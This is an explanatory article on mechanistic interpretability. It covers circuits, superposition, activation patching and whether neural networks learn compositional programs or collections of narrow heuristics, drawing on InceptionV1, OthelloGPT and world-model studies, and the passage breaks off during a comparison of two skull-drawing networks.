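# Circuits found inside neural networks, and whether they show that networks compute programs

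## Neural networks, circuits and what would count as a program

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in a list of numbers that represents an image, a sentence or an arithmetic problem, and puts out another list, such as a score for every possible label or next word. Engineers choose the network's general shape and a goal, and an automatic process called training determines the settings. Nobody writes the procedure that turns the input into the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from the settings to that procedure. They have found small groups of connected parts, called circuits, that appear to add numbers, copy names or detect cars. They disagree about whether these circuits show that training produces programs.

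### Neurons, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Two such neurons can be combined to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, one neuron computes max(0, a + b) and the other computes max(0, a + b − 1). Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives XOR. Without the nonlinear function, no choice of weights would work, because any stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR.

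Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Training starts from random weights. The network processes examples, a formula (the loss) measures how wrong its outputs are, and an optimiser nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with ordinary software, where people turn goals into source code and then compile it into a binary file that a machine can run. Training goes straight from the goal to the weights, without producing anything like source code in between.

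### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. The stream does no computing of its own, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token that might come next.

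Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it may read from. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The head also computes a value vector for each position, averages the value vectors weighted by attention, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The query and key weights therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output weights determine what it copies.

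Elhage and colleagues found an error that shows this division of labour. In a model with a single attention layer, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query and key weights direct attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and the value and output weights then raise the probability of words that tend to go with "keep". The value and output weights receive no information about which preposition came last, so the same head also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

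The MLP layer follows the attention heads in each layer and handles every position separately. It maps the vector to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies the nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI that many circuit studies use, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

### Features, circuits and superposition

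A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one curve neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. A feature can be represented by a single neuron or by a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition that raising or lowering the feature should change the associated behaviour. This condition matters because a network may contain information that it never uses.

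A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable piece of computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car neuron that is excited when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window, wheel and car features and the weights that connect them form a small circuit. Researchers studying language models often use larger units. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat whole attention heads as the nodes of a circuit, which is a coarser division because one head may do several jobs.

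In the next layer, InceptionV1's weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The general hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a toy network, and a similar one with only two dimensions can store three features. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the stored vector is the first arrow. Its components along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are present together, the components are ½,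 ½ and −1, and both features come back at half strength. The method therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. It makes single neurons hard to interpret, and researchers still dispute how far real language models depend on it.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

A diagram of connected parts proves little until researchers test it by interfering with those parts. The bluntest method is ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing how the network's output changes. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the part's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they replaced the part's output with its average over many similar sentences. For example, if a head passes on the name "Mary", averaging over sentences with random names removes the fact that the name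 is Mary but keeps the fact that it is a name.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one output, such as an MLP layer's, with the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carried information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of prompts determines which parts the experiment can find. A part that represents only that the answer should be a place has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, even if the network needs it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as the reason ablation with averages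 yields much more complete circuits than patching does.

The direction of the swap also affects the result. Suppose that a part C becomes active only when A and B are both correct. Putting a correct activation for A into an otherwise corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still wrong, but putting a corrupted A into a correct run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, a correct A restores the behaviour in a corrupted run, while a corrupted A does no damage in a correct run because B still activates C. An experimenter who only corrupted A might conclude that it is irrelevant. Real language models contain redundant components of this kind.

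A candidate circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when it runs alone. Researchers test this by ablating or patching everything outside the circuit. If the full network scores "Mary" 4 logits above "John" in some sentence and the isolated circuit scores it 3 logits above, the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference. Other measures, such as the one in *MechRL* (2026), compare the full distribution of predictions. The score depends on how researchers ablate or patch the rest of the network, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit only relative to a stated intervention and scoring method.

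Wang and colleagues ask that a circuit be complete and minimal as well as faithful. A complete circuit contains every part that the network uses for the task, and a minimal one contains no parts that the task doesn't use. All three criteria concern which parts matter, so a circuit could meet them perfectly without showing what procedure those parts carry out.

### What "program" can mean

Every neural network is a program in the trivial sense that a computer runs it, by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying ReLU. This is true even of a network with random weights that has learned nothing. The more substantive claim is about the structure that training put into the weights. *Deep learning as program synthesis* compares the architecture to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic elements that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Since the grid is the same whatever the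 chip does, only the configuration can count as a discovery. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* similarly compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to memory and the features to variables.

To define what counts as a program, *Deep learning as program synthesis* starts from what the standard models of computation have in common. They all build complicated operations by joining simple ones, and no single step has access to the whole problem. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and one step of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, reads a single cell of its tape. Program-like computation is therefore computation composed of simple, reusable steps, each of which acts on few inputs. Its opposite is a lookup table, which stores separate input-output pairs with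 no procedure linking them.

Parity shows the difference on a small scale. The parity of four bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A table for it needs sixteen entries:

| First two bits | Last two: 00 | Last two: 01 | Last two: 10 | Last two: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A chain of three XOR steps computes the same function. The first step combines the first two bits, and each later step combines the previous result with the next bit. For the input 1011, the steps give 1, then 0, then 1, and the last value is the answer.

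A neural network can take either form. The table version has one neuron for each of the eight inputs with odd parity. For instance, the neuron max(0, a − b + c + d − 2) fires only on 1011. The network adds up the eight neurons to get the parity. The chain version applies the pair of XOR neurons from above three times in a row. The two networks agree on all sixteen inputs, so no test of inputs against outputs could tell them apart. They differ only in mechanism, and the difference grows quickly with size. For thirty bits, the table needs more than a billion entries, while the chain needs 29 steps.

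Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction between real but tiny language models. Models with one attention layer amount to large tables of word patterns such as "keep … in mind". In models with two layers, an attention head in the second can use the output of a head in the first, which they say makes these models "much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

The phrase "few inputs" is a weak point in the definition. A neuron in a language model sums over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so hardly any network would qualify if the phrase applied to single neurons. Parity can also be computed by a network in which every neuron takes in the whole input. The network adds up all four bits at once, then checks whether the total is 1 or 3. This procedure has a clear intermediate quantity, the count, and is nothing like a table. The definition therefore has to apply to features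 and the steps between them, which gives the analyst some freedom in choosing the pieces. With enough freedom, almost anything can look like a program. *Deep learning as program synthesis* acknowledges this difficulty and raises the question of what would make a circuit a discovery "rather than just a pattern they liked".

### Five tests

The following tests limit that freedom. Each has a plain answer in the parity example.

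1. Does the network have identifiable intermediate variables? In the chain, one place holds the parity of the first three bits. The table network has no such place.
2. Do the steps compose, so that a later one works on the result of an earlier one? Those of the chain do. The eight neurons of the table network work side by side, and none uses the result of another.
3. Does the network reuse its parts? The chain repeats one operation three times, though each time with its own copy of the weights. InceptionV1 has a stronger kind of reuse, in which the same edge detectors feed the detection of wheels, faces and buildings.
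4. Does the network give correct results on inputs that it never met in training? Leave 1011 out of the examples, and the table network has no neuron for it and wrongly answers 0. The chain gets it right, because other examples already exercise every XOR step that it needs.
5. Does changing an intermediate variable have the effect that the proposed program predicts? Run the chain on 1001, save the parity of the first three bits, which is 1, and patch it into a run on 1011, where it was 0. The output should flip from 1 to 0.

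The tests differ in strength. Success on unseen inputs rules out a pure table, but it doesn't rule out a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives a right or roughly right answer on only part of the inputs. "If the first two bits match, answer 1 when the last two differ" is correct for half of all inputs, seen or unseen, and gives no answer for the other half. Analysts can easily read variables and composition into a network after the fact. The fifth test is the hardest to pass by luck, because the analyst must predict an output that the network would not otherwise give. Causal abstraction, a formal method for matching algorithms to networks, builds on this test.

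Researchers interpret the same circuits in three ways. Supporters of the program view think training tends to find compositions of simple steps, and that this is why networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. Supporters of the heuristics view think networks mostly run large collections of narrow rules, and that the clean algorithms are exceptions from small or artificial settings. Others think circuits underdetermine programs: the evidence usually fits several programs equally well, so finding a circuit does not settle which of them, if any, the network computes.

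## The view that training finds programs

Much of the evidence that training finds programs comes from one image classifier. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, many of them in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They expected a mess but found that they could "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that weights join features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously. They also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, which they call universality.

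They acknowledged stating these claims more strongly than their evidence allowed. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors in several other image classifiers, and some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places rather than objects. Olah goes further in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that a network with a different architecture is "literally learning the same weights". Even if universality holds, it is weaker evidence that networks learn programs than it may seem, because separately trained networks could also converge on the same narrow rules.

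### How InceptionV1 detects curves

In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, each neuron applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, these layers go from raw pixels to detecting curves, spirals, triangles and, crudely, very small heads.

Curve detection develops gradually over these layers. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Neurons in the third and fourth layers combine edges into line detectors and rough curve detectors. The rough curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Ten neurons in the fifth layer do not, and each responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels in one preferred orientation.

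The last step is visible in the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a rough detector to the full detector for the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the curve, so a rough detector that fires anywhere on the arc excites the full one. Rough detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and inhibit the full detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arc crosses five positions, each match adds 1, each opposing match subtracts 1, and the neuron's constant is −2. A complete arc gives 5 − 2 = 3. A straight line that matches at two positions gives 2 − 2 = 0. A curve facing the other way gives −5 − 2 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0.

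The same pattern of weights appears in rotated form for other orientations. The architecture does not require these rotated copies, so training must have produced them. Reuse across positions, however, is not evidence about training, because convolution builds it into the architecture.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of the ten neurons closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Strong responses went with curves in the right orientation, but these are rare. When the team weighted each response by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, since a closer look revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out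 a secondary function for the neuron.

The team also drew artificial curves, which look little like the photographs in the training data. Some of these drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average, so the detectors work on unfamiliar inputs. But barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, which shouldn't happen if the neurons follow a clean procedure for detecting curves.

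The most demanding check was in *Curve Circuits*, where Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the main ideas they had found in InceptionV1. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like InceptionV1's. The proposed procedure is therefore sufficient to detect curves in roughly the way that InceptionV1 does. It is harder to establish whether InceptionV1 does anything else with the same neurons, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

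### Cars and dogs

A car detector in a later layer applies the same method to parts of objects. Some neurons respond to car windows, using earlier detectors for rectangular shapes with reflective textures, and others respond to car bodies, using detectors for smooth, curved surfaces. The car detector combines both with wheel detectors. Its weights favour each part in its usual position, so it responds less when the parts are in the wrong places.

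This is composition, but the neuron adds up evidence without checking that every part is present, so strong evidence for two parts can make up for a missing third. The circuit still carries out a rough rule for recognising cars. Olah and colleagues describe another family of neurons, which respond where fine detail borders on blur, as one of several heuristics for finding the edges of objects. So a network can compose its steps like a program even when many of the steps are heuristics.

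Their circuit for dog heads comes closer to explicit logic. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either. A programmer would write this as two cases joined by "or". Training could have produced neurons that respond to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and the researchers were surprised that it did not. They also found more direct routes to the later neurons, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism.

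### From examples to a general hypothesis

Drawing on such cases, Zach Furman's January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning succeeds because training is, in effect, a search for simple programs that explain the data. His model is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter ones more weight. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can carry this out in full, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that training reaches similar results in a different way, with much less computation.

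The hypothesis depends on a distinction between parameters, effective program and function. The parameters are the network's weights, and the function is its mapping from inputs to outputs. The effective program is the procedure by which the weights compute that function. For example, the table and the chain for four-bit parity have the same function but different effective programs. Networks with the same number of parameters can differ in the size of their effective programs. If half of a network's neurons never fire, it works like a smaller network.

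Apart from InceptionV1, Furman relies mainly on a small transformer that learned to add numbers by turning them into angles. He treats the two networks as existence proofs that training can produce a program. He concedes that they can't show whether such networks are typical, and that results this clean are very rare. With today's tools, researchers usually explain only a small part of a real language model, and less convincingly than in these two cases.

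### Messy networks and the microprocessor

One objection is that researchers should find programs more often if networks generally learned them. Furman replies with a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that ran Atari games. They could measure the voltage of single transistors, or disable one and see which games stopped working. These methods did not reveal how the chip works, although it certainly runs programs. One transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, because the game's variables and subroutines don't correspond to single transistors. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things may look messy for the same reason.

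The analogy shows that a failed search is weak evidence when the tools operate at the wrong level. But everyone already knew that the microprocessor ran programs, while whether neural networks do is the point in dispute. A network full of narrow rules could look just as messy as one that runs a program in an unfamiliar format. If both views predict the same mess, finding it is not evidence for either, so the reply defends the hypothesis without supporting it.

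Furman thinks the clean cases exist because strong constraints, such as the sparse connections of a convolutional network, forced programs into a form that people can read. On his view, the programs in other networks are equally real but harder to read. The opposite explanation is that the constraints produced the programs, and that networks without those constraints learn something else. Similarly, researchers who added a penalty during training to make networks more modular think the penalty created modularity, while Furman thinks it made existing modularity visible.

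If supporters can reinterpret every result in this way, nothing could refute their view. But the view can still be tested, because if the structure was there all along, better tools should uncover it in networks that nobody has retrained. InceptionV1 provides a small example. Its ten curve neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports an analysis with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The analysis found additional curve detectors that fill gaps, and it split some neurons with several meanings into cleaner parts. The apparent disorder was therefore partly due to the limits of earlier tools, although InceptionV1 was already unusually easy to interpret.

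A claim about a single circuit is straightforward to refute. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The general hypothesis has no such test yet. Its supporters could provide one by saying in advance which networks should contain programs, how much of the networks' behaviour those programs should explain, and what result would count as failure.

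### Indirect evidence

Since circuits alone can't settle the question, Furman looks for support in the general success of deep learning. One argument is about how many parameters a network needs. For a broad class of methods, approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, twenty inputs require about 10 billion parameters, and forty require about 10²⁰. A photograph has far more than forty inputs, yet networks of practical size can classify photographs. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure, which Furman thinks is composition.

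Results about network depth also support this view. One example uses the function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, as 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½). Applying the function to its own output produces a graph with two peaks instead of one. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers with two neurons each produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer of n ReLU neurons can produce at most n + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 neurons for the same graph. Depth helps when a function consists of repeated steps. However, these results only show what networks can represent, and training might never find such a solution.

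Furman's other main argument starts from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017). They trained a network on correctly labelled images, and it did well on new images. They trained the same kind of network on randomly assigned labels, and it learned these almost perfectly too but was useless on new images. In Furman's account, a simple program explains the real labels and training finds it, while random labels leave nothing to learn except a lookup table. The experiment shows that generalisation depends on structure in the data, but it doesn't favour programs over heuristics, because random labels leave no useful heuristics to learn either.

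One commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that training can fail to find a program even when a short one exists. For example, a short program can compute the parity of k particular bits among n, but a network needs on the order of n^k steps to learn it, which is 10²⁰ for ten bits out of a hundred. The commenter also recalls an experiment in which a network had to compute the XOR of several simple image classifications. Learning broke down at around four classifications, but the network could handle up to twenty when it also received the correct answer for each one.

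Furman agrees that ideal induction and training differ substantially. He adds that training can't find pseudorandom functions either. These have short programs, but their outputs look random to any efficient test, and a network that could learn them would break modern cryptography. Training evidently favours, at most, programs that it can assemble gradually, where each partial version lowers the loss, rather than short programs as such. This is narrower than Solomonoff induction, and Furman himself expects training to build solutions incrementally.

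### Simple functions or short programs

Artemy, another commenter, argues that the talk of programs is unnecessary. A network is already a program, and all networks of one architecture have the same length, which is the number of parameters times the precision of each. So training can't select for short programs. Artemy thinks it finds simple functions instead. Performance on new inputs depends only on the function, so a lookup table that covers every possible input does just as well as an elegant algorithm for the same function.

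Furman answers that a function is simple only in the sense that some short program computes it, and that training depends on the current weights and their immediate surroundings, not on all the programs that might compute the function. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore develop differently. Suppose each has a spare neuron that doesn't affect the output. In the first network the neuron fires but its outgoing weight is zero, and in the second it never fires. If a larger outgoing weight would lower the loss, training will increase that weight in the first network, and the neuron will begin to affect the output. In the second, no small change to the neuron's weights affects the output, so training doesn't change them.

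This is a good reply to the suggestion that effective programs are superfluous, because such programs affect what a network learns next. But it doesn't justify inferring that a network contains a program from its success on new inputs. Artemy is right about that, which is why researchers need to examine the network's internals. Artemy also notes that the choice of architecture and training data affects how well networks generalise, which suggests that a general preference for simplicity doesn't fully explain generalisation.

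A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory objects that the hypothesis is trivial, because programs are functions and functions are curves, so learning a program is just a fancy kind of curve fitting. Furman replies that this has his claim backwards. He agrees that a search for programs is obviously a kind of function fitting, but his claim is that one kind of function fitting, deep learning, behaves like a search for simple programs. Fitting a polynomial doesn't, because the person who chooses the polynomial has already decided the form of the answer.

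The commenter then switched to asking whether anyone still doubted the hypothesis, and what else networks could be doing if not searching for fairly simple solutions made of parts. The commenter expected the results to resemble biological systems, which are largely modular but fragile and full of odd connections. Furman answered that many people do doubt it, and that critics still dismiss language models as shallow pattern matchers. The commenter's view is also weaker than the hypothesis, because a network could be modular and fairly simple but still do much of its work with rules that fail outside familiar cases.

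### Programs in continuous weights

All of this assumes that a network has a definite effective program, and Furman concedes that nobody has defined one. Programs are discrete, so replacing one addition with a subtraction produces a different program. But weights are continuous, and training changes them in small steps. This makes it hard to divide the possible weight settings into regions, one for each program. Somewhere on a path from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B, the program would have to change, but the network's behaviour changes smoothly along the path, so no point stands out as the boundary.

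The two parity networks illustrate the problem. A combined network can run the chain and the table side by side and output α times the chain's answer plus (1 − α) times the table's. Both are right on all sixteen inputs, so the combined output is right for every α. As α rises from 0 to 1, the network turns from a table into a chain without any change in behaviour. Causal tests don't reveal a boundary either. Repeating the earlier patch from 1001 into 1011 on the combined network flips the chain's answer to 0 but leaves the table's at 1, so the output is 1 − α. At α = 0.3 the output is 0.7, as one would expect of a network that is 30% program.

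Furman sees a possible solution in degeneracy. A weight setting is degenerate if the weights can move in some direction without changing the output for any input, at least to a first approximation. In the combined network, α = 0 is such a setting, because the weights inside the chain affect the output only when α is not zero. The point where the chain drops out therefore has a distinctive geometry, even though the network behaves the same for every α. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, studies such points and measures how degenerate they are.

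Turning this into a definition of programs will take more work. Training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero, so real networks will mostly be near degenerate settings rather than on them. The theory's classical results also concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings at once, but training follows a single path. Furman thinks the hypothesis needs a geometry in which similar programs lie close together and simple ones lie on the way to complex ones. That would explain how small steps can lead to a good program without searching through all of them. This geometry is still a conjecture, and researchers who say that a network contains a particular program still have to choose which differences in the weights to ignore.

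## The view that networks run many narrow heuristics

Supporters of the heuristics view argue that a network can perform well without a general procedure by combining many narrow rules. On their account, each rule that applies to an input adds to the scores of some of the possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

Single-digit multiplication shows how this could work. Suppose a network has to pick the product of 7 and 8 from the whole numbers up to 81, and four of its rules apply:

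| Condition that 7 × 8 meets | Answers that get a vote |
|---|---|
| One factor is even | Even numbers |
| One factor is 7 | Multiples of 7 |
| Both factors are above 6 | Numbers from 49 to 81 |
| Neither factor is 5 | Numbers that are not multiples of 5 |

Only 56 gets all four votes. The next-best answers, such as 42, 63, 64 and 70, get three each. None of the rules multiplies anything or contains the number 56. For 7 × 9, however, the first rule no longer applies, and 49, 56, 63 and 77 tie with three votes each. A further rule, "if one factor is 9, vote for multiples of 9", would break the tie in favor of 63, but the network has that rule only if training happened to produce it.

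In a transformer, a vote is an amount that a neuron or attention head adds to a token's logit. Some researchers think language models do arithmetic by adding up votes much like these, but the most closely studied example involves a board game.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, with no information about colours, rules or the shape of the board. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

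To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out a table of whole games but not local rules, because the same small arrangements of discs also occur in games that open differently.

They then looked for the board inside the network with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the difference to the choice of labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about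 to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate.

The network also uses this board. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.1 with it. In the original experiments, such edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This is strong evidence for an intermediate variable, since the outputs changed in line with the rules of Othello.

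### Local rules and a shared board

OthelloGPT appears to use many local rules, both to work out the board and to get from the board to the legal moves. The accuracy of its board doesn't reveal how it does either. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis that found a neuron with a rule about four squares in a row. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a disc on A4 often traps its neighbours. But the rule doesn't check who held B4 and C4 before the move. If A4 was legal only because of discs on a diagonal, the rule can assign the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct it.

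Other neurons respond to patterns that make one particular move legal, such as an empty square with an opposing disc diagonally next to it and one of the player's own discs beyond. Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts its activity for a given board position from at most four yes-or-no questions. In one late layer, these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

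They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The network therefore has partly separate mechanisms for patterns that a programmer would handle with one reusable check. In about two thirds of the first group, however, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must also support it.

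Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network mixes mechanisms. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions as expected, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler rules.

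People cite the same Othello network for both views. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats Othello results as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a system rather than just memorise patterns. That argument relies on the network's internal record of the board, while the argument for heuristics relies on the neurons that compute that record and read from it. The two findings are compatible, because a network can keep a well-organised record and update it with many narrow rules.

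The network's record of the board does seem to be well organised. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) recovered the board using one vector for each square, one for each of the three states a square can be in, and a matrix that pairs them up. This was as accurate as using separate linear probes, and took 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Editing the board through this representation also had the expected effects. The network thus reuses the same format to store different squares, but that doesn't show that it reuses the steps that work out each square's state.

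### Street maps and orbits

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of a board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore test longer continuations, checking whether a model allows the same ones after sequences that lead to the same state and different ones after sequences that lead to different states.

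They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One model was trained only on shortest routes. Given two new places, it found the shortest route between them 97% of the time, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from its activations. But it scored only 0.10 on the test of whether it treats equivalent states alike, on which the true map scores 1. Training on shortest routes teaches a model to avoid legal but roundabout turns, which may explain some of its other low scores. A model trained on random walks, which include such turns, still failed the equivalent-states test for about half of the states.

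These failures had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when they replaced half its turns. But a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate was much more accurate, so random mistakes alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

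An Othello network trained on random games passed the same tests, while one trained on championship games failed them, although the standard probes had shown little difference between the two. Whether a transformer learns a consistent state can therefore depend on its training data, and success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. They then tested what it would learn from a small amount of new data. If the model already relied on the masses, positions and velocities that determine an orbit in Newtonian mechanics, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on them.

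One such quantity is gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ separated by a distance r. After further training, the model predicted forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they did the same for a comparison model that received the true state, they got Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate heuristics.

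But failing a test for Newton's laws doesn't show that a model lacks any compact procedure. Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, without a theory of force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also attribute the failure to the original model's set-up. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with random starting vectors, which didn't encode which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces instead.

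The same kind of network can therefore learn either of two general procedures, depending on how much of the past it can read. This doesn't show which procedure, if any, the original model had learned. As with Furman's clean examples, it is also unclear whether the constraints revealed structure or created it.

### Duplicated and tangled parts

A network could also give correct answers everywhere and still be a patchwork of separate mechanisms. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if disconnected mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere with each other. They compare such representations to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted the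 same logic into many files instead of writing one function.

Their main example is a pair of networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour, so the activity of every neuron can be displayed as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers converted this network into a standard layered one. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image.

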